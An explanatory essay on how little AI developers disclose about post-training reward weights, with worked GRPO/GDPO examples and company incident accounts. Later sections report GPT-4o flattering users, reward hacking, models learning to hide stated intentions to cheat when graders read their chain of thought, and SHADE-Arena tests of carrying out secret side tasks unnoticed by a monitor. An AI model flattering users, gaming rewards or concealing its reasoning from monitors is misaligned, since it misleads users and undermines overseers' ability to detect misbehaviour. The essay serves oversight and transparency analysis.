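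Descriptions in words can still be useful. The DeepSeek and MAI-Thinking-1 reports describe their methods for merging specialist models clearly enough for another laboratory to try both and compare them. OpenAI's statement that it penalised flattery in training GPT-5 is also informative, because some companies may not have done so. But the reader can't tell from it how much correctness OpenAI was willing to give up for a less flattering answer, or whether it had to give up any.

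Some descriptions are so loose that nothing could contradict them. OpenAI wrote that it trained o3 on "diverse datasets, including" public information from the internet and information from partners, users, human trainers and researchers. Because "including" leaves the list open, the sentence would still be true if o3 had also learned from other kinds of data. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives this description no point for data acquisition methods.

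Anthropic got the point for a more specific answer about Claude 4, which listed public web pages, data from third parties, paid contractors and users who had opted in, and data that Anthropic had generated itself. But it lost a point elsewhere for the same reason as OpenAI. It wrote that it had used several methods to clean and filter its data, "including deduplication and classification". Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* records the scorers' objection that the word "including" left unclear whether the list was complete.

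The people whose judgements train a reward model work from instructions, so those instructions help determine what earns a high reward. Anthropic had published such instructions with its earlier research, but the same document's scorers gave the company no point because they couldn't tell whether it still used them. This seems right, because post-training has changed a lot since then and the old instructions are evidence about older models.

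Fully open releases such as Instella-MoE and Apertus 1.5 mostly provide files instead of descriptions of post-training. They show that a detailed account of post-training is possible, though their developers have less to lose than the frontier companies, since a competitor is unlikely to overtake OpenAI by copying a small research model.

Reports also describe the serving configuration mostly in words, and users can't learn from the description of GPT-5's router how often they will get the weaker model. DeepSeek gives more numbers because anyone who runs V4 on their own computers has to choose a reasoning mode and a context limit. The needs of such users may explain much of the detail in open-weight reports, since they need technical information to run a model but don't need to know how the company rewarded it during training.

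### The reasons companies give

Several companies told the 2025 Index's researchers that they were withholding information. Amazon acknowledged this for 33 indicators, Google for 30 and Anthropic for 27.

Anthropic said each time that the information was "proprietary and not disclosed publicly to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". It gave this reason for withholding both its exact method of filtering training data and the total amount of data, although a total rounded to a single digit would have earned the point. A competitor might well want to copy the filtering method, but would surely learn much less from the total. Giving the same reason for both suggests that Anthropic withheld information by default and didn't weigh the competitive harm of each disclosure separately.

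In a few places, Anthropic added to this answer. When asked which languages made up its training data, it pointed to Claude's results on a multilingual benchmark. A reader can learn from those results whether Claude is good at Spanish, but not why. When asked who had licensed data to it, Anthropic argued that naming them would not necessarily make its development of the model more responsible. That may be true, but there are other reasons to want the names. Authors and publishers, for example, might want to know where their work has gone.

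Google gave different reasons for different questions. It said that details of its training data could help attackers poison the data by planting harmful text where a company is likely to collect it. Google was also the developer quoted in the previous section that worried about what competitors could learn from figures for computation and parameters. It said that the industry had no standard way to report environmental effects, and it called the cost of building its models highly confidential.

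Most of these reasons don't apply to reward weights. An attacker who knows that brevity counts for a fifth of the reward has not learned where to plant harmful text. Knowing exactly how a company rewards refusals might help someone look for gaps in a model's safety training, but they could also look for them by sending the model requests. The argument about trade secrets is stronger, for the reasons in the previous section. But Google's version concerns what competitors could learn by combining several disclosures, so it is weaker when a company has disclosed hardly anything else about how it trained the model.

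Companies sometimes disclose sensitive matters when they see a reason to. Anthropic and Google both withheld some information on security grounds, yet both described how they protect their models' parameters from theft. The researchers had asked for a general account that would give a thief little help. A similar approach might work for rewards. A company could list a reward's components, or give each weight as a range, and keep the exact details private.

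The researchers suggest that companies also withhold lists of their training sources because of the risk of copyright lawsuits, a motive the companies do not mention. Copyright holders have sued several AI developers over training data, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one such case. This risk might partly explain why companies disclose little about their data, but not why they disclose little about rewards, since copyright does not cover a numerical weight such as 0.2.

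Ten of the 23 companies that the researchers approached took no part in the Index. Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined, and Zhipu AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, did not reply. One company said its team was too busy to prepare a report. Another said this kind of transparency was not appropriate for companies that sell to businesses. That is hard to accept, because the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Business customers may ask for more information than consumers do, since they can be held responsible for what a model does in their products.

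Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* argues that frontier companies could disclose more if they wanted to, and that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company cares about it, not on industry-wide incentives. The best evidence is the range of scores. Mistral and Midjourney earned none of the 34 points for data, computing power and training methods, but IBM earned all of them, so competition does not make such disclosures impossible.

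However, IBM may have had little to lose, because its $10 million model was not at the frontier. The researchers found that companies were most secretive about computing power for the models thought to have used the most of it, as one would expect if secrecy protected something valuable. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the Index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all scored between 31 and 46. The researchers suspect that large companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but see little to gain from a high one. Both explanations are probably partly right. Some disclosures would harm the frontier companies, but they also withhold information that they could disclose with little harm.

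The heads of two of these companies have since promised more openness. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI as saying the company wants to be "extremely transparent", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as writing that "the public deserves to know what is going on". Ritchie suggests that they start by publishing the amount of computing power used to train each model, which the companies already have. A separate figure for post-training, like the one IBM gave for its costs, would be more informative about that stage. In the 2025 Index, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic earned any of the nine points for computing power.

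## How rewards are combined and why the missing weights matter

The effect of a reward weight depends on the scores it multiplies and on what the training algorithm does with the total. This makes weights harder to compare across companies than figures for computing power, which mean much the same thing whichever company publishes them. The missing weights can matter a great deal, but readers couldn't determine their effect if a company published only the weights.

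### The weighted sum and the advantage

The usual way to combine several scores is to multiply each by its weight and add the results:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

Here r₁ might be a score for correctness and r₂ a score from a reward model trained on human preferences. Suppose a model writes two answers to a question. Answer A is correct but curt, and scores 1 for correctness and 0.2 for preference. Answer B is wrong but pleasant to read, and scores 0 and 0.9. If both weights are 1, A's total is 1.2 and B's is 0.9, so training makes A more likely. If the company halves the correctness weight, A's total falls to 0.7 while B's stays at 0.9, so training makes the wrong answer more likely. The totals are equal when the correctness weight is 0.7 times the preference weight.

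In either case, a company could truthfully write that it rewarded correctness and human preference. Some faults in released models followed changes in what companies rewarded (see the next section).

GRPO doesn't use the total directly. It converts each answer's reward into an advantage, using a formula that appears in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on an earlier reasoning model:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

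The group is the set of answers to one question, and the standard deviation measures how widely their rewards vary. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. With equal weights, A and B have a mean reward of 1.05 and a standard deviation of 0.15, so A's advantage is +1 and B's is −1. Halving the correctness weight swaps the signs. When a group has only two answers and their rewards differ, the advantages are always +1 and −1, so a correctness weight of 0.71 has exactly the same effect as a weight of 100.

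The effect is more gradual in a larger group. The table adds answer C, which is correct and fairly well liked, and answer D, which is wrong and not well liked.

| Answer | Correctness | Preference | Advantage with equal weights | Advantage with correctness weight halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.2 | +0.40 | −0.29 |
| B | 0 | 0.9 | −0.29 | +0.48 |
| C | 1 | 0.6 | +1.31 | +1.26 |
| D | 0 | 0.4 | −1.43 | −1.45 |

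C and D hardly move. C beats D on both scores, so no positive weights could put D ahead. The weights affect the order only when the two scores rank a pair differently, as they do for A and B. How often that happens depends on the questions and the model. If people nearly always preferred correct answers, the preference weight would have little effect on correctness.

### Why the weights alone are not enough

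Multiplying every weight by ten doesn't change the normalized rewards, because the rewards, the group mean and the standard deviation all become ten times as large and the tens cancel. Only the ratios between weights matter, so knowing that a company gave brevity a weight of 0.2 is uninformative without the other weights.

The ratios can also mislead a reader who doesn't know the range of each score. In *GDPO*, a paper from Nvidia, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) used two equally weighted rewards to train small models to use software tools. The score for making the right tool calls ran from −3 to 3, six times the range of the score for correct formatting, which was 0 or 1.

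Dividing by the standard deviation can give a component with a tiny weight a large effect. Suppose two answers are both correct and differ only in a brevity score with a weight of 0.01. The short answer's total is 1.01 and the long one's is 1.00. The mean is 1.005 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if one answer had been right and the other wrong. Brevity alone determines the advantages on this question, despite its small weight. As a model improves, more of its groups consist entirely of correct answers, so such a component can come to influence much of the training.

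How often this happens depends on which questions the company keeps. *MAI-Thinking-1*, Microsoft AI's June 2026 report on a reasoning model, describes generating 128 answers to each question and discarding the question unless between 10% and 80% of them earn a positive reward. When 80% of the answers are correct, the standard deviation of the correctness score is 0.4. A short correct answer's advantage then exceeds a long correct answer's by only about 0.01 ÷ 0.4, or 0.025. The gap in the all-correct group was 80 times as large, at 2. Two companies could therefore publish identical reward weights and end up with noticeably different models because only one filtered out easy questions.

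Some developers leave out the division. According to Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek did so for V3.2, the model before V4. Without the division, the advantages in the brevity example shrink to ±0.005, and multiplying all the weights by ten makes every advantage ten times as large. A reader who knows only that a company used GRPO can't tell which version it used. DeepSeek says it kept the settings for V4's specialists "closely aligned with our prior research", but that research includes models trained both ways.

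### Normalising each reward separately

Liu and colleagues argue that GRPO goes wrong by adding the rewards before normalising them. Suppose two answers are each scored on two rewards, and each reward is 0 or 1. If one answer earns both rewards and the other earns neither, GRPO gives the better answer an advantage of +1. If the better answer earns only one reward and the other still earns neither, its advantage is still +1, so the larger improvement gets no more weight in training than the smaller one.

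Their alternative, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), normalises each reward within the group, then multiplies by the weights and adds, and finally rescales the results across the whole training batch. Before the final step, an answer with both rewards gets +2 and an answer with one reward gets +1. (Liu and colleagues calculate the standard deviation slightly differently, so their own figures are 1.41 and 0.71.)

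Under GDPO, a brevity weight of 0.01 has roughly the small effect a reader would expect. When both answers are correct, correctness contributes nothing to their advantages and brevity contributes ±0.01, which stays small compared with the advantages from other questions in the batch.

The normalisation method also changes the result for A and B. After separate normalisation, A has +1 for correctness and −1 for preference, and B has the reverse. Equal weights now produce a tie, so the favoured answer changes at a correctness-to-preference weight ratio of 1 instead of 0.7. If a company gave correctness a weight of 0.8 and preference a weight of 1, GRPO would make the correct answer more likely and GDPO would make the wrong one more likely. Other researchers have begun to use GDPO. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026), for instance, uses it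 to train a model to search for information, so a reader can't assume that every developer normalises the total.

In Nvidia's experiments, GDPO usually did better than GRPO. On the tool-use task, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32.8% accuracy after GDPO and 30.2% after GRPO, and it formatted its output correctly 81% of the time instead of 76%. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation also keeps some of the lost information, but the model trained that way never learned the format.

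Liu and colleagues then trained three models on mathematics, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Across 15 comparisons on five benchmarks, GDPO gave higher accuracy in 10 and GRPO in four, each time by less than a percentage point for GRPO. The largest gap was on AIME, a mathematics competition, where the smallest model solved 29.4% of the problems after GDPO and 23.1% after GRPO. Before this training it solved 29.8%, but 91.5% of its answers exceeded the length limit. None of the models had more than 7 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how much the choice of method matters for frontier models.

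The most useful experiment for judging missing weights comes from Liu and colleagues, who held the correctness weight at 1 and lowered the length weight from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The share of AIME answers over the length limit moved by no more than 1.3 percentage points at 0.75 and 0.5, and clearly rose only at 0.25. Their explanation is that a model tends to maximise the easiest reward first, almost regardless of its weight, and keeping an answer short is much easier than getting it right.

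Changing the rule had a larger effect. When an answer could earn the length reward only if it was correct, the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy under GDPO rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Lowering the length weight had a steadier effect with this condition in place. Under a similar condition, B could not score higher than A with any positive weights, because B would get no credit for being well liked.

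An undisclosed weight may therefore matter little. Halving the correctness weight reverses the order of A and B, but halving the length weight barely changed a real model's behaviour. Outsiders can't tell which kind of weight a company has left out, or whether the company attached conditions that matter more than the weights.

### Formulas with some of the numbers

DeepSeek disclosed more about R1's rewards than it later did about V4's. The company first trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, with this reward:

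reward = accuracy + format

The format score checked whether the model put its reasoning between the right tags, and DeepSeek states that it weighted the two scores equally. R1-Zero tended to mix English and Chinese in its reasoning, so DeepSeek added a language score for R1, measured as the proportion of words in the target language. DeepSeek says plainly, as release reports rarely do, that adding this score slightly reduced performance in its own tests and that it kept it because the reasoning became easier to read.

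In the final stage of reinforcement learning, the formula was:

reward = reasoning reward + general reward + language reward

The reasoning reward was again an accuracy score plus a format score. The general reward, for questions without a checkable answer, was a reward model's score plus a format score. DeepSeek gives no coefficients, so each term apparently had a weight of 1.

If accuracy and format each score 0 or 1, a correct answer can't score lower than a wrong one because of its language alone, since the language score is never more than 1. It could score lower if it also broke the format. For general questions, the effect of language and format can't be calculated because the formula gives no range for the reward model's scores. DeepSeek trained one reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers and another for safety on 106,000 labelled examples. With the same printed weights,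 format and language would usually decide which of two answers training encouraged if their helpfulness scores typically differed by 0.1, but would hardly matter if they differed by 10.

Weights can also change during training. DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, because it found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its score without doing what the designers wanted. The weight on preference was effectively zero for about three-quarters of the stage, so a single number for each weight would not have described this run.

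Microsoft AI published a formula with the numbers filled in:

reward = task reward + 0.5 × language score − 0.25 × length penalty

The language score starts at 1 and loses 0.005 for every non-English word in the reasoning, so it reaches zero at 200 words. The length penalty is the answer's length as a fraction of the maximum, multiplied by the proportion of answers to that question that were correct. Answers of the same length therefore lose more reward on easy questions than on hard ones. Because Microsoft discarded questions on which more than 80% of answers were correct, the language and length terms can reduce a correct answer's reward by at most 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.8, or 0.7. If the task reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, these two terms can't make a wrong answer score higher than a correct one. Microsoft set the length weight to zero for the final stage, which allowed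 answers of up to 128,000 tokens.

Only Microsoft's employees can confirm that the training run used these values. But the values are specific enough for another laboratory to try, and readers can use them to rule out one way the model might have learned to be wrong.

Microsoft was less specific about safety and honesty. For safety, it gave any response that broke its policies the lowest possible reward and scored the rest with a weighted mixture whose weights it did not publish. It rejected a plain weighted average because a response that broke the policies could still earn a good total. In an audit, the reward model, which judged general quality, had given at least 3 out of 5 to 87.8% of the responses that broke the policies.

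Microsoft gave the order of its honesty rewards but not their sizes. A confident correct answer earns the most, a confident error is penalised the most, and declining to answer is neutral. Hedged answers aside, if a correct answer earns 1, declining earns 0 and an error loses 0.25, a model maximises its expected reward by answering whenever it has more than a 20% chance of being right. If an error loses 3, it should answer only above 75%. Microsoft's description fits both penalties, although a user would find one of the resulting models far more reliable than the other.

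### Teacher weights and other settings in DeepSeek-V4

With V4, DeepSeek stopped mixing rewards for different domains in a single final stage. It merged its specialist models by on-policy distillation instead, which minimises a weighted sum of differences between the student and its teachers:

loss = w₁ × D(student ‖ teacher 1) + w₂ × D(student ‖ teacher 2) + …

D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the student's and the teacher's next-token probabilities. It is zero when the probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. DeepSeek says only that the weights typically reflect each teacher's relative importance.

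The weights given to different teachers could change what a student learns. Suppose that, on the same question, a mathematics teacher begins its answer with an equation 90% of the time and a writing teacher does so 20% of the time, and both otherwise begin with a sentence. If the student learned from both with equal weights, the loss would be lowest when the student began with an equation 60% of the time. If the writing teacher had three times the mathematics teacher's weight, that figure would be 38%.

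A student probably learns from one relevant teacher at a time. Lambert and Timbers describe the general method this way, and DeepSeek sorts its training samples by teacher. Each teacher's weight still matters because every sample changes the same parameters, but the number of samples per teacher matters too. Giving the coding teacher twice as many questions has roughly the same effect as doubling its weight. Even if DeepSeek published all the weights, a reader would also need the training mixture to know how much influence each teacher had. The same question about influence applies to Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which Lambert and Timbers say went through two rounds of distillation from more than ten teachers.

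Distillation doesn't eliminate reward weights either. Each specialist had its own rewards, so there are more settings to disclose than there were for R1.

In V4's case, the judge was the model in training. A judge that is still learning might give the same essay 0.5 one day and 0.7 the next, whereas a fixed rule gives the same answer the same score throughout training. The points for each item in a rubric are also weights. To know what DeepSeek rewarded in an essay, an outsider would need the rubrics, the judge's parameters at several points in training, and the weight on the judge's score.

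DeepSeek also doesn't disclose the size of the length penalties for V4's different reasoning modes. Suppose that 10,000 extra tokens of reasoning raise the chance of a correct answer from 60% to 70%, and that a correct answer earns a reward of 1. The extra reasoning raises the expected total reward only if the penalty is below 0.01 per thousand tokens. The size of the penalty matters to customers who pay by the token because it affects how much reasoning they pay for.

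Some settings act like rewards but don't appear in any formula. DeepSeek's computing cluster sometimes interrupts a model partway through an answer. If the system restarted the answer, short answers would be more likely to be finished, and the model would gradually learn to write less. DeepSeek noticed this and saves each answer token by token so that the model can resume. A company that overlooked the problem would favour short answers without knowing it, and even an honest list of its reward weights wouldn't reveal this.

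### Whether behaviour reveals the weights

If a company won't disclose its reward weights, outsiders might try to infer them from the model's behaviour, an approach called inverse reinforcement learning. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) showed that even a complete record of optimal behaviour fits many different rewards. One is a reward of zero for everything, which makes all behaviour equally good (Brown University lecture slides, 2024). Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward that most clearly separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives. This gives a single answer but doesn't show that the company used that reward.

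The same difficulty arises with A and B. If a perfectly trained model always writes A, an outsider can conclude that the correctness weight is more than 0.7 times the preference weight, but can't tell whether the ratio is 0.71 or 100. Other questions with different scores would narrow the range if the outsider could score the answers the way the company does.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved exactly which rewards remain possible given various kinds of evidence. An agent that always takes the best action reveals less about its reward than one that acts partly at random but takes better actions with greater probability, because those probabilities show how much better one action is than another. Even with unlimited observations of the partly random agent, two kinds of change to its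 reward are undetectable.

Potential shaping adds points when the agent reaches a situation and removes them when it leaves. For example, a grader that gave a model five points for writing an outline and removed them when the answer was finished would lead to the same behaviour as a grader that ignored outlines. Redistribution moves reward between the possible results of one action without changing the average. It matters little for ordinary text, where writing a token has only one result, but it could matter for an agent whose tools return unpredictable results.

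These theorems don't rule out an outsider recovering the weights in principle. Potential shaping doesn't change the difference in total reward between two finished answers to the same question. An outsider who knew the exact probability of each answer, and how strongly training favoured higher rewards, could in principle calculate that difference. For a model like R1, whose training also penalised it for moving away from an earlier checkpoint, the outsider would also need that checkpoint's probabilities. If they had the company's graders too, they could score each answer on every component and solve for the weights.

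Frontier models fall far short of these conditions. Companies keep their graders private, and for closed models they also keep the earlier checkpoints private. The theorems also assume that the agent responds to one fixed reward. GRPO rescales the reward for every question, and V4's final stage trained it to match its teachers' probabilities, so neither fits the assumption well. Skalse and colleagues warn that real behaviour is unlikely to match the models in their proofs exactly, and that real datasets may be small. Related scores are also hard to separate. If thorough answers are nearly always long, a model's behaviour offers little evidence about whether the company rewarded thoroughness or length.

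Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried the approach on language models. They used a known reward to train two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text. They then tried to recover that reward by comparing the models' non-toxic outputs with toxic ones from before the training. The recovered rewards distinguished toxic sentences from harmless ones with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger.

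But many different rewards did about equally well. For the smaller model, Joselowitz and colleagues examined eight with similarly high accuracy and found that some mainly penalised toxic sentences while others mainly rewarded harmless ones. They consider this variety a strength because each version is a plausible account of what people want, but it is a weakness for anyone trying to establish which reward a company used. Their task was also far easier than an outsider's would be with a frontier model. The reward had a single component, so there were no weights to separate, and the researchers had the model from before reinforcement learning.

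The results show that an outsider can't find a unique reward from behaviour alone, without assumptions about how the model was trained. An outsider can still test a company's claim, though. If a company said that it weighted correctness much more heavily than preference, and its model often gave well-liked wrong answers to questions it could answer correctly, a reader would have some reason to doubt the company. This evidence would be fairly weak, because Nvidia's experiments show that a model may not follow the weights closely.

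Skalse and colleagues point out that the ambiguity is harmless when every reward that fits the evidence leads to the same result. Someone who only wants to know how a model answers medical questions can test it on them without knowing the true reward. The ambiguity becomes a problem when someone uses an inferred reward to predict behaviour in a new setting. Skalse and colleagues prove that if actions have different consequences there, evidence from the old setting may place almost no limit on the inferred reward. A reward inferred from a model's conversations could therefore be a poor guide to what the model will do as an agent with access to a company's files.

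An evaluator would learn much more from access to a company's grader than from access to its model. Skalse and colleagues show that the total rewards for complete sequences of actions determine the underlying reward almost entirely, except for a restricted form of potential shaping and the rewards for situations that can never arise. An evaluator who could submit answers to the grader and see the total scores could observe which answers the company had rewarded instead of inferring this from the model's behaviour.

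## What companies' accounts of training faults reveal

Companies rarely explain in their release reports how they rewarded a model, but they sometimes do so later, after something has gone wrong. OpenAI has described why GPT-4o flattered its users and why later models kept mentioning goblins. Anthropic and OpenAI have both admitted that their graders read reasoning they were not supposed to see. These accounts are some of the best public evidence of how small training choices affect frontier models, although each comes from the company that made the mistake.

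### Flattery in GPT-4o

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see the problem, and it changed the system prompt that night as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day.

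OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gave a fuller explanation on May 2 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had combined several changes, each of which looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One was a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the new reward probably also encouraged flattery directly.

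OpenAI acknowledged that the relative weights of rewards shape a model's behaviour, but it didn't disclose those weights from before or after the update, so readers can't tell whether it lowered the weight on the primary signal or kept that weight and diluted the signal's influence by adding another reward. OpenAI also didn't explain what the primary signal measured.

OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of its release tests measured it. OpenAI launched the update anyway, which it later called "the wrong call". The user trial was a poor check for sycophancy because it counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback OpenAI had just added to the reward. A model trained to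 earn more thumbs-ups should do well in such a trial whether or not its answers have improved.

Users could confirm the flattery from their own conversations but couldn't check its cause, and once OpenAI withdrew the update, they could no longer test the model at all. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't mention retraining the model without the new reward, which would have been the most direct test. It promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behaviour problems block a release. OpenAI later reported using a sycophancy score in GPT-5's rewards, which suggests that it took the problem seriously, though outsiders can't verify that report either.

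### Goblins

In November 2025, after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking the model for verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Since the launch, "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more common. OpenAI didn't find this alarming at the time. It investigated again after GPT-5.4, when mentions of the creatures became still more frequent, and published the results in *Where the goblins came from* (2026).

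The "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose, produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so its responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses did. The Nerdy system prompt asked for playful language, which could explain part of the difference. To see whether training had also contributed, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers that contained creature words with answers to the same training task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to favour the answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins.

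This percentage would be more useful if OpenAI had also stated the number of datasets. It could mean 16 out of 21, which a reward with no preference would match or exceed by chance about 1.3% of the time, or 160 out of 210, which would be far stronger evidence. OpenAI also didn't publish the weight of the Nerdy reward.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. The company's explanation is that it reuses some of its models' answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning. Once the reward had made goblins more common, they got into the examples, and training on the examples made them more common still. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, and identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as similar habits. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

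OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality in ChatGPT, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. Even a complete list of GPT-5.5's reward weights might not have explained why, because some of the habit may have come from training examples that earlier models wrote.

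Outsiders can check one part of this account. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress GPT-5.5's habit of mentioning goblins, and it published a command that starts Codex without the instruction. Anyone who can use Codex can read the instruction and compare the model's answers with and without it. The comparison would show whether GPT-5.5 has the habit and how well the instruction suppresses it, but it couldn't show that the Nerdy reward caused the habit.

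### Graders that read private reasoning

Anyone who used ChatGPT could see the flattery and the goblins, but users could not have noticed an error that Anthropic disclosed in April 2026. A reasoning model writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Another program can monitor this text for signs that the model intends to misbehave. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) recommends this monitoring but warns that it may be fragile. Letting the grader see the reasoning during reinforcement learning can damage it. A model that writes "I'll cheat on this test" and loses reward for it may learn to leave out the sentence and cheat anyway.

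Anthropic tries to keep its models' reasoning away from its graders, but it reported in a risk update on Claude Mythos Preview that a technical error had given reward code access to the reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes (individual attempts at a training task). The affected tasks involved operating graphical interfaces, office work, and a small set of scientific and technical problems. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic didn't know how much the error had changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thought it might have affected the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. Anthropic redacted some nearby passages in the update to protect its intellectual property.

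Even with the redactions, this admission is more specific about post-training than the model's system card, where Anthropic mentions only "substantial post-training and fine-tuning" intended to make the model follow the company's published values. The admission implies that the three kinds of task made up at least 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. Outsiders rarely know this kind of detail about a closed model's training mixture.

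*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a critical response from the AI safety group Redwood Research, points out that this was at least the second such accident. An earlier error had exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, near the end of training. Anthropic had also exposed the reasoning of an older model, Claude Opus 4, apparently because it had not told staff clearly whether to avoid doing so. Redwood argued that a company's safety assessments become untrustworthy if it can't be sure that training went as planned, and that similar carelessness with a more powerful model could be fatal.

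Redwood also argued that Anthropic could have prevented the error with little effort. It estimated that a reasonably reliable process for catching such errors would take a couple of person-weeks to build, and that looking at 100 random grader inputs would probably have revealed this one. A random sample of 100 episodes will almost certainly include an affected one if the error rate is 8%, but the chance is only about 1% if the rate is 0.01%. For rarer errors, Redwood suggested changing only the reasoning in many episodes and checking whether the reward changed.

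Redwood also thanked Anthropic in the post for its openness and noted that the company's safety argument relied little on readable reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guessed that these accidents weren't the main reason Claude models put less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's models do.

Commenters on *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* disagreed about whether the exposure mattered. One argued that the reward for an office task depends on whether the model completes it, so the reasoning would make no difference. Another replied that a grader would naturally mark down a stated intention to cheat. Anthropic's update supports the second commenter, at least for some episodes, because it mentions that the code with access to the reasoning sometimes included preference models.

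Anthropic does not appear to have replied to Redwood directly, but it returned to the subject in its August 2026 Risk Report. The blogger thezvi's post *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes the company's new estimates of how many episodes were affected. The earlier figure for Opus 4.7 in the table comes from a comment on Redwood's post.

| Model | Earlier information | August 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|
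| Claude Opus 4.6 | Affected, with no figure for this error | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 8% | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.8% | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Affected much less than Opus 4.7 | 0.27% |

The estimate for the newer Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was 2.7%, which Anthropic described as a lower bound, according to a news summary on Webull. The company now aims for less than 0.1%. It also admitted that it had found more sources of exposure after believing it had removed almost all of them.

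It isn't clear why the estimates fell. The August figures count only episodes that Anthropic went on to train on, and the earlier ones may have counted more. With the lower estimates, a sample of 100 episodes would still almost certainly have revealed the error in Mythos Preview (5.1%), but would have had only an 18% chance of revealing it in Opus 4.6 (0.2%). This matters for Redwood's argument because Redwood thought a few hours' work should have been enough to find the error in Opus 4.6. Redwood later wrote that all three models had an exposure of 8%, although Anthropic had given that figure only for Mythos Preview.

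Anthropic became more pessimistic about the damage as the estimated exposure fell. By August, according to thezvi, it believed the error had substantially damaged the monitorability of Mythos Preview. The evidence came from SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out a secret side task without a monitor noticing. But a commenter on Redwood's post, citing the Opus 4.8 system card, noted that the large fall in exposure between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 had no significant effect on stealth in the same test. Outsiders therefore have no good estimate of how much exposure causes harm.

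In the August report, Anthropic also described a mistake in a training weight. It had built a fine-tuning dataset to teach the model to admit bad behaviour. A bug gave all the model's turns in the dataset a weight of 1, so training taught the model to behave badly as well as to report it. At that stage, the model was about twice as likely as Mythos Preview had been at a comparable point to continue harmful text that testers had placed in its side of the conversation. Fixing the bug largely corrected the behaviour, but Anthropic still restarted training from before the mistake to produce Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The weight applied to examples, not rewards, but the case shows that a single number can be informative when a company also reports its effect.

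### The same error at OpenAI

In its post about Anthropic, Redwood Research had applauded OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in keeping its models' reasoning away from graders. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made the same kind of mistake. It had built a system to detect the problem, scanned its earlier training runs and found that some graders had seen the reasoning. One of these graders had scored 1.5% of the attempts in GPT-5.4 Thinking's training. OpenAI sent Redwood a draft of its analysis, and Redwood published its assessment as *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

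OpenAI concluded that the error had probably done little harm. Graders that saw the reasoning gave much the same scores as graders that didn't, and the company's measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training for another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on the measure, but it didn't do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

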